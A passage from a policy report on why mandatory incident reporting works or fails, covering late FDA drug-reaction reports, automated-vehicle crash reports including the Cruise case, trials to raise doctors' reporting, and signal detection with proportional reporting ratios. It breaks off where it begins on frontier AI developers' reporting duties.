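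By Andrews's figures, companies were late with about 12% of reports involving a death and about 9% of other reports. They submitted 6.4% of the death reports at 16 to 90 days and almost 6% after that, compared with 5.2% and 4% of the other reports. BioPharma Dive counted 160,383 late reports, 40,500 of which involved deaths.

A company might have good reasons to take longer to report a death, such as waiting for hospital records. BioPharma Dive cites a Tufts University researcher who argues that accuracy should not come second to speed. But the FDA wants the raw report first and accepts the company's findings later as a follow-up. Careful checking could explain a delay of a few weeks, but it is a poor explanation for six months, and Ma and colleagues saw no plausible practical reason for delays that long. Another possible explanation, based on the model, is that companies have more to lose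 by reporting a death than a rash, because a death does more damage to the product. The study cannot show what anyone at the companies intended, and about 88% of the death reports arrived on time.

The 90% on-time figure covers only reports that companies eventually sent, so the study can't measure underreporting. Companies can also make a late report look punctual by recording a false date of receipt, or avoid the deadline by classifying a serious event as minor. The FDA has sent warning letters about both practices, so the true share of late reports is probably higher than 9.9%.

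The maximum penalty is severe, because the FDA may withdraw approval of a drug if its manufacturer fails to report. After Ma's study appeared, the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills urged the agency to start using that power against a few of the worst offenders. A severe penalty has little effect on companies that are confident the FDA will never impose it. GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion to settle federal charges that included withholding safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia. But the settlement covered several drugs and many kinds of misconduct, so companies cannot use it to estimate the penalty for a late report.

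### Crashes of automated vehicles

A car crash is much harder to overlook than a drug reaction. In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered more than 100 manufacturers and operators to report any crash in which an automated driving system or a driver-assistance system had been on during the 30 seconds before impact. An automated driving system drives without a human's attention. The driver-assistance systems covered by the order steer and control speed under a person's supervision.

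Companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day of learning of them and send an update within ten days. These included crashes in which someone died, someone was taken to hospital or a vehicle hit a pedestrian. Operators of automated driving systems also had to report less serious crashes monthly. Companies faced fines of more than $20,000 a day for each violation of the order.

NHTSA had no comparable count from before the order, so nobody can calculate how much reporting rose. The first data, published in June 2022, did show a flaw in duties that depend on what a company knows. Manufacturers that monitor their cars more closely have more to report, so they look more dangerous. Tesla reported 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Its cars send it crash data automatically, whereas some competitors learn that the system was on only if a customer complains, perhaps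 months later. NHTSA therefore warned against using the counts to compare companies.

The Cruise case shows that a company can file a report on time and still conceal the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging, which its staff already knew about.

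The omission came out within weeks. The crash had happened on a city street, a rescue crew had freed the woman from under the car, and the car's cameras had recorded everything. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report, under an agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. California's utilities commission imposed a separate penalty of $112,500. Losing the permits almost certainly cost Cruise far more than the fines, because it could no longer run its driverless service in the state.

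### When does a duty work?

One explanation for these differences is that a duty works when outsiders can see the event, the definition is clear and somebody audits the reports. In the model, visibility and audits raise the chance of discovery, while a clear definition makes it harder to claim that an event did not count. The table compares the main cases, but its middle columns are judgements and the results measure different things.

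| Duty | Who else may see the event | Definition | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss doctors | Often nobody who suspects the drug | Requires a suspicion about cause | None known | Reports for 5% of admissions caused by drug reactions |
| US hospitals, to states | Patients and families, who may not know it was avoidable | Varies by state | Mostly of events already reported | 1 of 8 captured events |
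| US hospitals, to Medicare | Laboratories | Detailed, with doubtful cases | Some checks of submitted data | 4 of 9 captured events |
| US nursing homes, serious falls | The hospital that treats the resident | Fairly clear | Comparison with hospital records is possible | 57% of falls |
| Drug makers, to the FDA | The person who told the company | Clear, but the company grades severity | Some enforcement letters | 90% on time; share sent unknown |
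| Automated vehicles | Police, passengers, other drivers | Clear | Investigations after serious crashes | Share reported unknown |

The explanation fits the top of the table, where all three conditions are weak and reporting is poor. It fits nursing home falls less well. A fall that sends a resident to hospital with an injury is visible to outsiders and easy to define, yet many of these falls go unreported. Visibility evidently helps little unless somebody compares the hospital's record of the injury with what the home reported, because the record is no threat to the home until then.

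Comparing six duties in different industries can't separate the effects of the three conditions, because the events that are easiest to see also tend to have the clearest definitions. The two duties with the best prospects, those for drug makers and automated vehicles, are also the two for which nobody has measured the share of events reported. Companies may report nearly everything they know, or they may just be good at producing reports. A state could measure how much audits matter by randomly choosing half its hospitals, announcing random reviews of their patient files, and comparing how much reportable harm the two groups then report.

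The Cruise case suggests a further condition, which is that auditors can check what a report says as well as whether it exists. Witnesses could establish that a crash had happened, so Cruise had good reason to report it, but only the video and the people at the scene could supply the detail that Cruise left out. An auditor who checked only whether a report existed would have passed Cruise's. Checking the content requires a record of the event other than the report, and the company may hold the only one.

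### Reporting too much

Penalties for silence can also produce too many reports. Staff often can't tell whether an event meets the legal definition, and if the regulator punishes omissions but never needless reports, the safe course is to report doubtful cases. Suppose that q is the chance that an event really is reportable and c is the cost of filing, while p is again the chance of discovery and L is the fine. A firm that cares only about money files when

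q × p × L > c, or equivalently q > c ÷ (p × L)

If filing a report costs $500, and a firm that fails to report has a 10% chance of being discovered and fined $50,000, it minimizes its expected costs by filing anything with more than a 10% chance of being reportable. If legislators raise the fine to $500,000, the threshold drops to 1%.

Suppose the firm has 100 events that each have a 60% chance of being reportable and 400 that each have a 5% chance. Under the smaller fine it files the first 100, of which about 60 are reportable. Under the larger fine it files all 500, of which about 80 are reportable. The regulator gains about 20 reportable cases and 380 false alarms, and the share of reports that are reportable cases falls from 60% to 16%. If its staff can read only 100 reports, chosen at random, they now see about 16 reportable cases instead of 60.

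A clearer definition improves on this because it makes it clearer whether doubtful events must be reported, without giving the regulator more to read. If the definition stays vague, more frequent audits have the same drawback as larger fines, since p and L enter the formula in the same way. This matters for the AI laws that back their reporting duties with fines.

Hospitals show little sign of over-reporting. They volunteered only seven of the 79 captured events that they did not have to report. Pennsylvania required hospitals to report every event, but they reported only three of 22. Hospitals report defensively only when they face a credible threat, and few seem to face one.

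NHTSA ran into this problem when operators reported many minor collisions under its original order, including low-speed bumps in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi. In 2025 the agency extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five and stopped requiring reports of minor automated-vehicle crashes that caused less than $1,000 of property damage. The change saves work for the agency and operators, but it also removes reports of some small collisions that might reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt. Property damage is a crude guide to danger, because a robotaxi that brakes too late and barely touches a cyclist's wheel causes almost none.

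## Do training, payment, easier forms and new reporters raise reporting?

Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of immunity or of a legal duty to report. Researchers have run several trials in which they taught randomly chosen groups of health workers to report drug reactions, then compared their reports with those of other health workers. On average, training in person or by telephone roughly tripled reporting, but from a very low level, and much of the gain disappeared within months. The evidence on payment, easier forms and new kinds of reporter is thinner.

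### One-hour visits in northern Portugal

In *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues (2006) included every doctor in the national health service in the north of Portugal. They assigned four areas, with 1,388 doctors, to training and 11 areas, with 5,063 doctors, to a control group. Assigning whole areas makes it less likely that trained doctors will share what they learned with the control group. Between March and July 2004, trainers gave the training group one-hour sessions on gaps in knowledge that an earlier study had found, along with a reminder card and a report form. The researchers then counted reports for 13 to 16 months.

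Before the training visits, the doctors chosen for them sent 7.6 reports a year per 1,000 doctors, or one per doctor every 130 years. The visits added about 90 reports a year per 1,000 doctors, while reporting in the control group did not rise significantly. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the team estimated a tenfold increase (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 27.5). Even after the visits, they sent only about one report per doctor every ten years. If all of them attended, the programme took about 11 hours of doctors' time for each extra report in a year.

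The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Before the trial, doctors in the control group had reported about 50% more than the other doctors, so the two groups were not quite alike. ISRCTN's *An educational intervention to improve adverse drug reactions reporting* (2006), an entry in a public register of trials, dates the trial's registration to June 2006, two years after the visits. Readers therefore can't use the register to check which results the team had planned to analyse.

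### Later trials found smaller effects

*Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance to improve the knowledge, attitude and the report* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 11 randomised trials of training, five of which had complete counts of reports.

| Published | Who received training | Trained / control | Reports relative to control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
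| 2006 | Doctors, Portugal | 1,388 / 5,063 | 10.2 (3.8–27.5) |
| 2008 | Pharmacists, Portugal | 342 / 1,091 | 5.9 (2.0–17.4) |
| 2011 | Pharmacists, Portugal (workshop or telephone call) | 364 / 1,103 | 3.2 (1.3–7.8) |
| 2012 | Doctors, Portugal (workshop) | 438 / 5,107 | 4.0 |
| 2012 | Doctors, Portugal (telephone call) | 1,034 / 5,107 | 1.0 |
| 2015 | Doctors, Spain | 2,120 / 3,614 | 1.7 (1.1–2.5) |

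Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024) combined the five trials in a Cochrane review, *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, and estimated that training triples reporting (1.5 to 5.9 times). They rated the certainty as low, partly because the trials' results differed far more than chance would explain. The effect in Spain may have been small because the control group there had access to a continuing education course on drug safety. Figueiras co-authored all five trials, so no independent team has confirmed the result.

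Potlog, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, randomly chose one of three Israeli medical centres for a training programme and used the other two as the control group. The two groups' scores for reporting behaviour did not differ significantly. The trial was too small to settle much, because with only one trained hospital we can't separate the effect of the programme from whatever else was different about that hospital.

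### Workshops, telephone calls and fading

*Workshop- and Telephone-Based Interventions to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Herdeiro, Ribeiro-Vaz and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial of two ways of delivering the training. Some doctors were invited to a workshop where they worked through a real case and filled in the form for it. Others got a telephone call in which they were asked whether they had ever suspected a drug reaction, what difficulties they had had in reporting, whether they remembered the ways to report, and whether they thought their own role mattered. Over 20 months, doctors in the workshop group sent four times as many reports as the control group. The calls raised reporting only in the first four months.

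Only 200 of the 1,472 doctors assigned to a workshop or a call took part. The team counted reports from everyone assigned, whether or not they took part, which prevents keen volunteers from making the training look better than it was. The workshops must therefore have more than quadrupled reporting among the doctors who came. But the published interval for the workshops, 3.86 to 4.08, looks much too narrow. By a rough calculation, that precision would require about 5,000 reports from the workshop group, or more than 11 per doctor, in a region where doctors hardly ever report.

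The benefit of workshops fades quickly at first and then more slowly. Cervantes-Arellano and colleagues combined the workshop trials and calculated odds ratios, which for events this rare are close to the ratio of reporting rates. The odds ratio was 17 at four months, 4.0 at eight, 3.5 at 12 and 3.1 at 16. Some of the early increase may have come from doctors reporting reactions they already had in mind. The review's table swaps the sizes of the workshop and telephone groups in the 2012 trial. If the calculation also swapped them, it understated the effect of workshops.

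The contrast between workshops and telephone calls suggests that practice matters more than persuasion. A doctor who has filled in one form knows what counts as a reaction and how long a report takes, so the workshop helps at two steps of the reporting chain. The calls dealt mostly with attitudes and memory, but they also lasted only a few minutes, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the content or the time made the difference.

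### Payment

Payment raises the benefit of reporting (B in the model of the reporter's decision). Irish researchers had tried paying a fee for reports by 1990, and Swedish researchers later tested a small reward. Doctors in two Swedish counties received the same letter about reporting, but for six months those in one county also received two lottery tickets for each report. Reports from that county rose 59% from the same months of the previous year, to 57. Reports from the other county, which sent 49, did not increase.

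With so few reports, the difference could be due to chance. Allowing only for random variation, the results are compatible with the tickets producing anything from a tenth fewer reports to nearly three times as many. Swedish law required doctors to report serious reactions, so the tickets rewarded them for something they already had to do. In a survey of doctors in the county that offered the tickets, 80% of respondents did not think a small payment would help.

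Shalviri and colleagues describe hospital schemes in China and Spain that paid doctors a bonus of 1% of their salary for reporting. The Spanish hospital also held meetings twice a year and gave doctors reminder cards and a list of the most important reactions. The Chinese scheme also fined doctors twice the bonus if they failed to report or missed a reaction. A hospital can enforce such a fine better than a national regulator can, because it holds the patient records and can check them for unreported reactions.

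The combined estimate for the two schemes is a fourfold increase in reporting after a year, but the interval runs from a fall of two-thirds to a 57-fold rise. Neither study had a control group, and the Chinese government introduced new rules on antibiotics and similar drugs during the scheme in China. Reporting rose sevenfold at a Saudi hospital that offered staff an extra month's salary, a day off and an employee-of-the-month award, but that study also had no control group.

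These studies can't show whether reporting falls when payment stops. The Swedish counts cover only the six months of the offer, and the Chinese and Spanish schemes appear to have still been running when the data end.

### Forms, letters and feedback

Easier forms seem to help most when they are part of paperwork that staff already have to complete. In one study of 5,967 participants, a hospital added questions about drug reactions to the standard discharge form, which records each patient's diagnoses and procedures. The number of reports about doubled (estimated range 1.1 to 3.8 times). The added questions reduce the effort of reporting and remind the doctor to think about drug reactions. Similarly, in the Vancouver hospitals, a tool built into routine care collected several times as many comparable reactions as a separate form.

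Shalviri and colleagues judge the evidence on other changes to forms to be very uncertain. These changes include a link to the form in electronic patient records, forms printed in bulletins and prescription pads, and a redesigned website for reporting errors. *Effectiveness of the Med Safety mobile application in improving adverse drug reaction* (Kiguba, Mwebaza and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan for a cluster-randomised trial of a reporting app in Uganda, which would be a much stronger test of easier reporting than most studies of these changes.

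Two Swedish trials sent clinics letters or emails about drug reactions. Their combined estimate was 1.28 times as many reports, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 3.91. *Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Chiang, Rode and Sarkar, 2025), a summary of the Cochrane review for family doctors, concludes that letters and emails do not affect the number of reports. That conclusion is too strong, because the interval includes both a halving and a near quadrupling. Letters are cheap, so even a small increase could be worthwhile, but a trial would need many more clinics to detect it.

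No study in the Cochrane review tested feedback on its own. The closest evidence concerns patients in Britain and the Netherlands. Al Dweik and colleagues note that some British patients complained of hearing nothing after they reported. This complaint did not come up in the Netherlands, where the authority sends a tailored reply to every report. The contrast suggests that replies make reporters more satisfied, but it does not show that satisfied reporters send more reports.

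### Nurses and patients

Another approach is to let more people report. When Swedish researchers invited nurses to report, the nurses reported 39 reactions, and doctors' reporting stayed close to the previous year's level. Bäckström, Ekman and Mjorndal, in *Adverse drug reaction reporting by nurses in Sweden*, concluded that the nurses' reports added to doctors' reports rather than replacing them. They judged all the nurses' reports appropriate, and eight of the 39 reactions were not on the drug's label.

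In 2007 Sweden extended reporting of adverse drug reactions to all nurses. A survey of 453 nurses three years later found that 58% knew they could report and 14% had done so (Ekman, Petersson and colleagues, 2012, *Awareness among nurses about reporting of adverse drug reactions in Sweden*). Allowing nurses to report evidently achieves little if many of them don't know they can. Sweden's overall reporting rate rose from 465 reports per million inhabitants in 2004 to 629 in 2009, but nurses were included for only part of that time and many other things could have contributed.

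In 2012, patients in the European Union gained a legal right to report directly to the authorities. They sent 48,782 reports in 2015, 30% more than the year before. *The value of patient reporting to the pharmacovigilance system*, a review of 34 studies by Inácio, Cavaco and Airaksinen, found that patients report different reactions than health workers do, including some that were previously unknown. Patients' reports often concern drugs that act on the brain and nerves, and they describe the effect on daily life in more detail.

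Many of the reactions that patients report would probably have gone unreported otherwise. In a British survey that Al Dweik and colleagues reviewed, 7.8% of patients said one reason they reported was that a health worker had not reported the reaction. Other patient reports must duplicate doctors' reports, but there seems to be no estimate of how many do.

It is harder to say how many signals came from patients. Of the 14 observational studies that Inácio and colleagues reviewed, only one was mainly about patients' contribution to detecting signals, and it found that patient reports complement those from health workers. Most of the others compared the two groups' reports, which can show that patients mention different things but not whether a regulator acted on them. Critics worry that patients add noise by reporting reactions that are already well known.

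### Were the extra reports useful?

Extra reports could add paperwork without adding useful information. The team in the first Portuguese trial classified the reports, which makes it possible to check this. The table compares the mix of reports before the visits with the mix of reports that the visits added.

| Kind of report | Share before the visits | Share of added reports |
|---|---|---|
| Serious reaction | 57% | 33% |
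| Drug very likely responsible | 71% | 72% |
| Reaction not previously known | 21% | 31% |
| Recently marketed drug | 49% | 47% |

The added reports were about as likely as the old ones to show a convincing link to the drug, and somewhat more likely to describe an unknown reaction, which is what regulators most want to hear about. A smaller share were serious, but the number of serious reports still rose from about four to about 34 a year per 1,000 doctors. The shares before the visits are rough because these doctors were then sending only about ten reports a year in total.

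Other trials had mixed results. In the workshop trial, serious reports rose nearly sevenfold while all reports rose fourfold. In Spain, reports in which the drug was very likely responsible rose only 1.1-fold, so most of the extra reports there probably described less certain cases. Regulators ask for reports on suspicion alone, so this is not necessarily a fault. Neither lottery tickets nor payment clearly lowered quality. In the Swedish county that gave out tickets, 40% of the reported reactions were serious, compared with 32% in the other county.

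Shalviri and colleagues wanted to compare the number of false reports, but none of the 15 studies had counted them. This gap is especially serious for payment, because a doctor paid for each report has a reason to send doubtful ones.

### Comparison with immunity and legal duties

| Measure | Change in reports | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training, in person or by telephone | About 3 times (1.5–5.9), fading over months | Five randomised trials with a shared co-author |
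| Questions added to the discharge form | About 2 times (1.1–3.8) | One study |
| Lottery tickets | 1.6 times (0.9–2.8) | Two counties, 106 reports |
| Bonus of 1% of salary, with other measures | 4 times (0.3–57) | Two before-and-after studies |
| Moving pilots' reports from the FAA to NASA, with similar immunity | About 10 times | One before-and-after comparison |
| Legal duty on doctors | No measurable gain | Comparisons between countries |
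| Legal duty on Canadian hospitals | Hospitals' share of reports rose from 1.3% to 9% | One before-and-after comparison |

These effects depend heavily on the starting point. If a system receives reports of 6% of drug reactions, the typical figure in Hazell and Shakir's review, tripling the number of reports would still leave 82% unreported. Pilots usually know when they have broken a rule, so more of them were in a position to report as soon as they trusted the recipient. Training has to be repeated, whereas an immunity rule or a better form keeps working.

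The evidence for training, though flawed, is the strongest in the table because the trials had control groups. The tenfold rise in aviation reports under NASA has no such comparison. The first Portuguese training trial also found a tenfold rise, but the combined estimate from all five trials is less than a third of that. The aviation figure might also shrink if the change could be repeated.

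## What can still be learned when most events go unreported?

Spontaneous reports help regulators find many harmful drugs because unusual patterns in the reports can be visible even though most reactions go unreported. Looking for these patterns works well for rare illnesses, badly for common ones, and hardly at all in a field with only a handful of events a year.

### Comparing one drug's reports with all the others

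A regulator usually doesn't know how many people have taken a drug or how many it has harmed. It does know what people complain about, so it can compare the mix of complaints about one drug with the mix for all the others. One standard measure, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses, is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It is the share of a drug's reports that mention a given illness, divided by the same share for other drugs:

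PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

The letters stand for the four counts in this invented example:

| | Reports of liver failure | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 6 | b = 494 | 500 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Liver failure makes up 1.2% of the reports about the new drug and 0.1% of the rest, so the PRR is 12. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression* gives the common cut-offs for a signal: a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far a count departs from what chance would produce. If the new drug had the same mix of reports as the others, about 0.5 of its 500 reports would mention liver failure, rather than 6. For a rare illness, chi-squared is close to (6 − 0.5 − 0.5)² ÷ 0.5, or 50, so the example easily meets all three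 cut-offs.

*Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) used a different test, which required at least five reports and a PRR whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 1. The interval here runs from about 5 to 27, so the example passes that test too.

The calculation doesn't use the number of patients, and underreporting cancels out if it is uniform. Suppose doctors report 6% of every kind of reaction to every drug. With complete reporting, the new drug would have had 100 cases of liver failure among about 8,300 reactions, which is still 1.2%. The PRR is distorted when doctors report one combination of drug and illness more or less readily than others. Even when underreporting is uniform, it can leave too few reports to reach the minimum of three.

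Passing the cut-offs does not show that the drug caused the illness. Panajotovikj and Mestres counted 8,485 drugs and 24,537 terms for adverse events in four large databases, which makes more than 200 million possible pairs. Most pairs never occur, but some of the others will pass the cut-offs by chance, so people have to check the results. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2018 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2019), agency staff reviewed 2,204 potential signals in detail in 2018, about four-fifths of them from its report database. The agency's safety committee assessed 114 confirmed signals, some of which came from national regulators, and recommended new product information for 50.

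Badly organised data can also hide a side effect that enough people have reported. Fluoxetine, the antidepressant best known as Prozac, appears under 378 names in the FDA's database. Maciejewski, Lounkine and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way for de-risking preclinical*, found four reports of sexual dysfunction when they searched only for "Prozac", too few to stand out from chance. When they combined all the names, they found 87 reports and a ratio of nearly seven.

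### Six reports of a rare illness, six of a common one

If the new drug has a million users and causes liver failure in one of every 10,000, it harms 100 people. At 94% underreporting, the regulator can expect about six reports, and the chance of receiving fewer than three is only about one in 18. Sudden liver failure in a healthy person is also unusual enough that a doctor will probably ask what the patient has been taking.

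Suppose instead that the drug causes 100 heart attacks, and that heart attacks make up 2% of reports about other drugs. Without the extra risk, the drug would have 500 reports, ten of them mentioning a heart attack. With the six extra reports, it has 16 out of 506, or 3.2%. The PRR is 1.6 and chi-squared is about 3, so the drug falls below both thresholds, although it has harmed just as many people.

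Six extra reports is probably too optimistic. If 5,000 of the million users would have had a heart attack anyway, the drug caused only one in 51 of the heart attacks among users. Doctors can't tell which ones, and they have little reason to suspect a painkiller when an older patient with high blood pressure has a heart attack.

### Rofecoxib

This happened with rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller sold as Vioxx. More than 80 million people took it between its launch in 1999 and September 2004, when the manufacturer withdrew it because long-term use raised the risk of heart attack and stroke.

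Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, reconstructed what regulators could have seen at the time about rofecoxib and heart attacks. In the World Health Organization's database, the first report of a heart attack with rofecoxib as a suspected cause dates from the last quarter of 2003. The pair crossed the signal threshold a year later, after the drug had been withdrawn. The team also searched medical records covering 30 million people in four European countries, which include heart attacks whether or not anyone suspects a drug. In those records the signal was visible in 2000, when heart attacks were about 4.5 times as frequent during rofecoxib use as at other times. The ratio later settled near two.

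The early figure is shaky because it rests on fewer than 50 heart attacks and the method does not adjust for other differences between users and non-users. Patadia's team notes that getting access to such records can take six months to a year.

Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, controlled for those differences better. They found 3,218 British rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. One analysis compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods, so that fixed traits such as sex cancel out. The risk was 83% higher during use, and two years of data would have been enough to detect it. That estimate may be too high, because rofecoxib was becoming more popular and patients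 were more likely to be taking it in later periods. The other analysis compared these patients with similar users who had had no such event. The risk was only 18% higher, and detecting it took three years of data. Even this slower method would have found the problem about two years before the withdrawal.

Hospital admissions alone may have been enough to reveal rofecoxib's heart risk. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that stays for heart attacks at two Boston hospitals were 18.5% higher while rofecoxib and a similar drug, celecoxib, were both on sale. The excess appeared eight months after rofecoxib's launch and disappeared within a month of its withdrawal. Data from two hospitals cannot rule out other causes, but the timing is consistent with harm from rofecoxib.

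Maciejewski and colleagues, however, found that heart attacks and strokes made up a large share of the FDA's rofecoxib reports from 1999 onwards, and that physicians filed most of the reports before a trial publicised the risk in November 2000. This would mean that spontaneous reports did contain an early warning. But their timeline appears to place each report at the date of the event, so a report filed in 2005 about a heart attack in 2000 would count towards 2000. The WHO's late start may also be partly due to national regulators forwarding reports slowly. It is therefore unclear how much an alert analyst could have seen in the reports in 2000.

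More reports might not have changed the outcome. In June 2000 the FDA received results from a trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller. The difference was attributed to naproxen protecting the heart. Rofecoxib's label carried a warning from April 2002, but the drug stayed on sale for more than two years afterward.

### When the count changes and the hazard does not

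Of the WHO's 2,422 reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib, 93% were submitted after the drug's withdrawal but described events from before it. The largest surges in reports came in 2006 and 2008, years after the withdrawal. Patadia's team attributes this to publicity and suggests that lawsuits may also have contributed.

The invented liver example shows how strongly publicity can distort a PRR. If news coverage raises the share of liver failures reported for the new drug from 6% to 30%, the regulator receives 30 reports instead of six. The PRR rises from 12 to about 57, although the drug harms the same number of people. This is called notoriety bias, and it can also follow official warnings. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* describes an example from France, where reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle, more than doubled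 after a warning in 2001.

In 2007 the manufacturer of a thyroid medicine sold in New Zealand changed the tablet's colour, size and taste but not its active ingredient. According to *The Nocebo Effect*, the country had received 14 adverse-event reports about the medicine in 30 years, and then more than 1,400 in 18 months. A decade later, the New Zealand government moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted about six reports a month before any news coverage, 26 a month around the time of three newspaper stories, and 79 a month while four television items aired. Reports then returned to their earlier level.

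MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects feel them, or blame the medicine for symptoms they would have had anyway. But the counts could also have risen simply because patients who already had symptoms learned from the news where to report them. Either way, a regulator who read the rise as a sudden increase in the drug's toxicity would probably have been wrong. The monthly figures varied widely, so the average of 79 is imprecise.

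Publicity about one drug can make it the subject of a large share of a system's reports. After a similar change to the thyroid medicine Levothyrox in 2017, French patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects, which *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* puts at 42% of all those collected in France that year.

A new rule can affect the number of reports as much as a news story can. Since 22 November 2017, drug companies have had to send the EMA reports of non-serious reactions in Europe as well as serious ones. Reports from the European Economic Area rose 89% in 2018, to just over a million, and the agency attributes the increase mainly to the rule. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* found that reports also rose relative to the number of patients with prescriptions, particularly between 2017 and 2018, so more prescribing does not explain the growth.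 Most of it came from consumers reporting non-serious reactions.

Such a rule can also weaken signals. If it brings in 1,000 reports of mild nausea about the new drug and none about other drugs, liver failure falls from 1.2% of the new drug's reports to 0.4%, and the PRR falls from 12 to 4. If the rule instead doubled the non-serious reports for every drug, the PRR would barely change.

Official measures to encourage reporting don't always raise the number of reports immediately. The EU keeps a list of medicines under "additional monitoring", for which it particularly encourages reports of adverse reactions. Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, followed 11 substances for a year before and after they joined the list. None showed an immediate jump in reports, though reports rose gradually afterwards.

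### From the first report to withdrawal

A signal protects people only once someone acts on it, which can take years. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched for every medicine that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn because of harm since 1950. The median gap between the first report of the reaction and the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and the middle half of the gaps ranged from one to 15 years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years.

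In 71% of the withdrawals, the best evidence was case reports, meaning descriptions of individual patients without a proper comparison group. Underreporting evidently did not stop these reports from being useful. But when the first report came sooner after a drug's launch, the wait between that report and the withdrawal was no shorter. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country.

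The six-year delay may be an underestimate, because Onakpoya's team took the first report from the published literature and a regulator may have received one earlier. The study also includes only drugs that were eventually withdrawn. A drug launched in 2005 could enter the sample only if it was withdrawn within about eight years, so the delay for recent drugs looks shorter than it will once slower withdrawals are included. This may explain some of the fall from six years to three. Some of the delay may also have been reasonable, since withdrawing a useful drug because of a few coincidences harms the patients who need it.

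### A field with ten events a year

Drug regulators can still learn when most events go unreported because they receive millions of reports. Suppose instead that an industry has ten serious events in a year and that each has a 6% chance of being reported, independently of the others. The chance that none is reported is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. If each event has a 50% chance of being reported, that figure falls to 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

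A year without reports is therefore much weaker evidence that nothing happened in the system with a 6% reporting rate than in the one with a 50% rate. Suppose a regulator initially thinks ten events and no events are equally likely. After a year without reports, the probability of ten events falls only to about 35% at the 6% rate, but to about 0.1% at the 50% rate. At the 6% rate, it takes 48 events in a year to bring the chance of receiving no reports down to about 5%, compared with about four events at the 50% rate. The same arithmetic will apply to California's first summary of AI incidents, where a low number could mean few incidents or few reports.

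Ratios like the PRR are no help at this scale, because with ten events and a 6% reporting rate, the chance of receiving three or more reports is about 2%. The regulator has to learn from the content of each report instead. Two pilots' reports, for example, were enough for NASA to alert the FAA to the altitude problem near Las Vegas. One well-documented report can show that a hazard exists, but at a 6% reporting rate, no number of years without reports can rule a hazard out unless the regulator has another way to check for it.

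An absence of reports is even less informative when events are clustered within companies. The calculation above assumes that each event has an independent chance of being reported, as it might if ten different doctors each saw one patient. Events at a single company usually pass through the same legal department, which applies the same reading of the law to all of them. The table shows the extreme case, in which each company reports either all of its events or none.

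| How the ten events are spread | Chance of no reports if firms report 6% of the time | Chance of no reports if firms report 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One at each of ten firms | 54% | 0.1% |
| Two at each of five firms | 73% | 3% |
| Five at each of two firms | 88% | 25% |
| All ten at one firm | 94% | 50% |

The expected number of reports is the same in every row, 0.6 in the first column and five in the second, but the rows differ in how unevenly the reports arrive. If all ten events happen at one firm, the regulator hears about all of them or none, so even a 50% reporting rate leaves a 50% chance that it hears about none. Real firms will usually fall between this and full independence, since a company may report a death that has reached the newspapers but not the other events.

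Clustering also makes changes in report counts over time misleading. If the one firm with incidents hires a more cautious lawyer, the count could go from zero to ten in a year with no change in the hazard. The firm would then look like the most dangerous in the industry, much as Tesla did when data sent automatically by its cars produced most of the driver-assistance crash reports.

Inspections have the same problem. If each of ten firms has one event, an inspector who reads the full records at any one firm will find an event. If all ten events are at one firm, an inspector who picks a firm at random has a 90% chance of finding nothing.

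## What must frontier AI developers report, and what protection do they get?

Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so which incidents regulators learn about will depend on how a few legal departments interpret the rules. California has required these companies to report certain incidents since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union also imposes reporting duties. In October 2026 the White House told AI companies that they were obliged to report, but no federal statute required it.

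### Which events count

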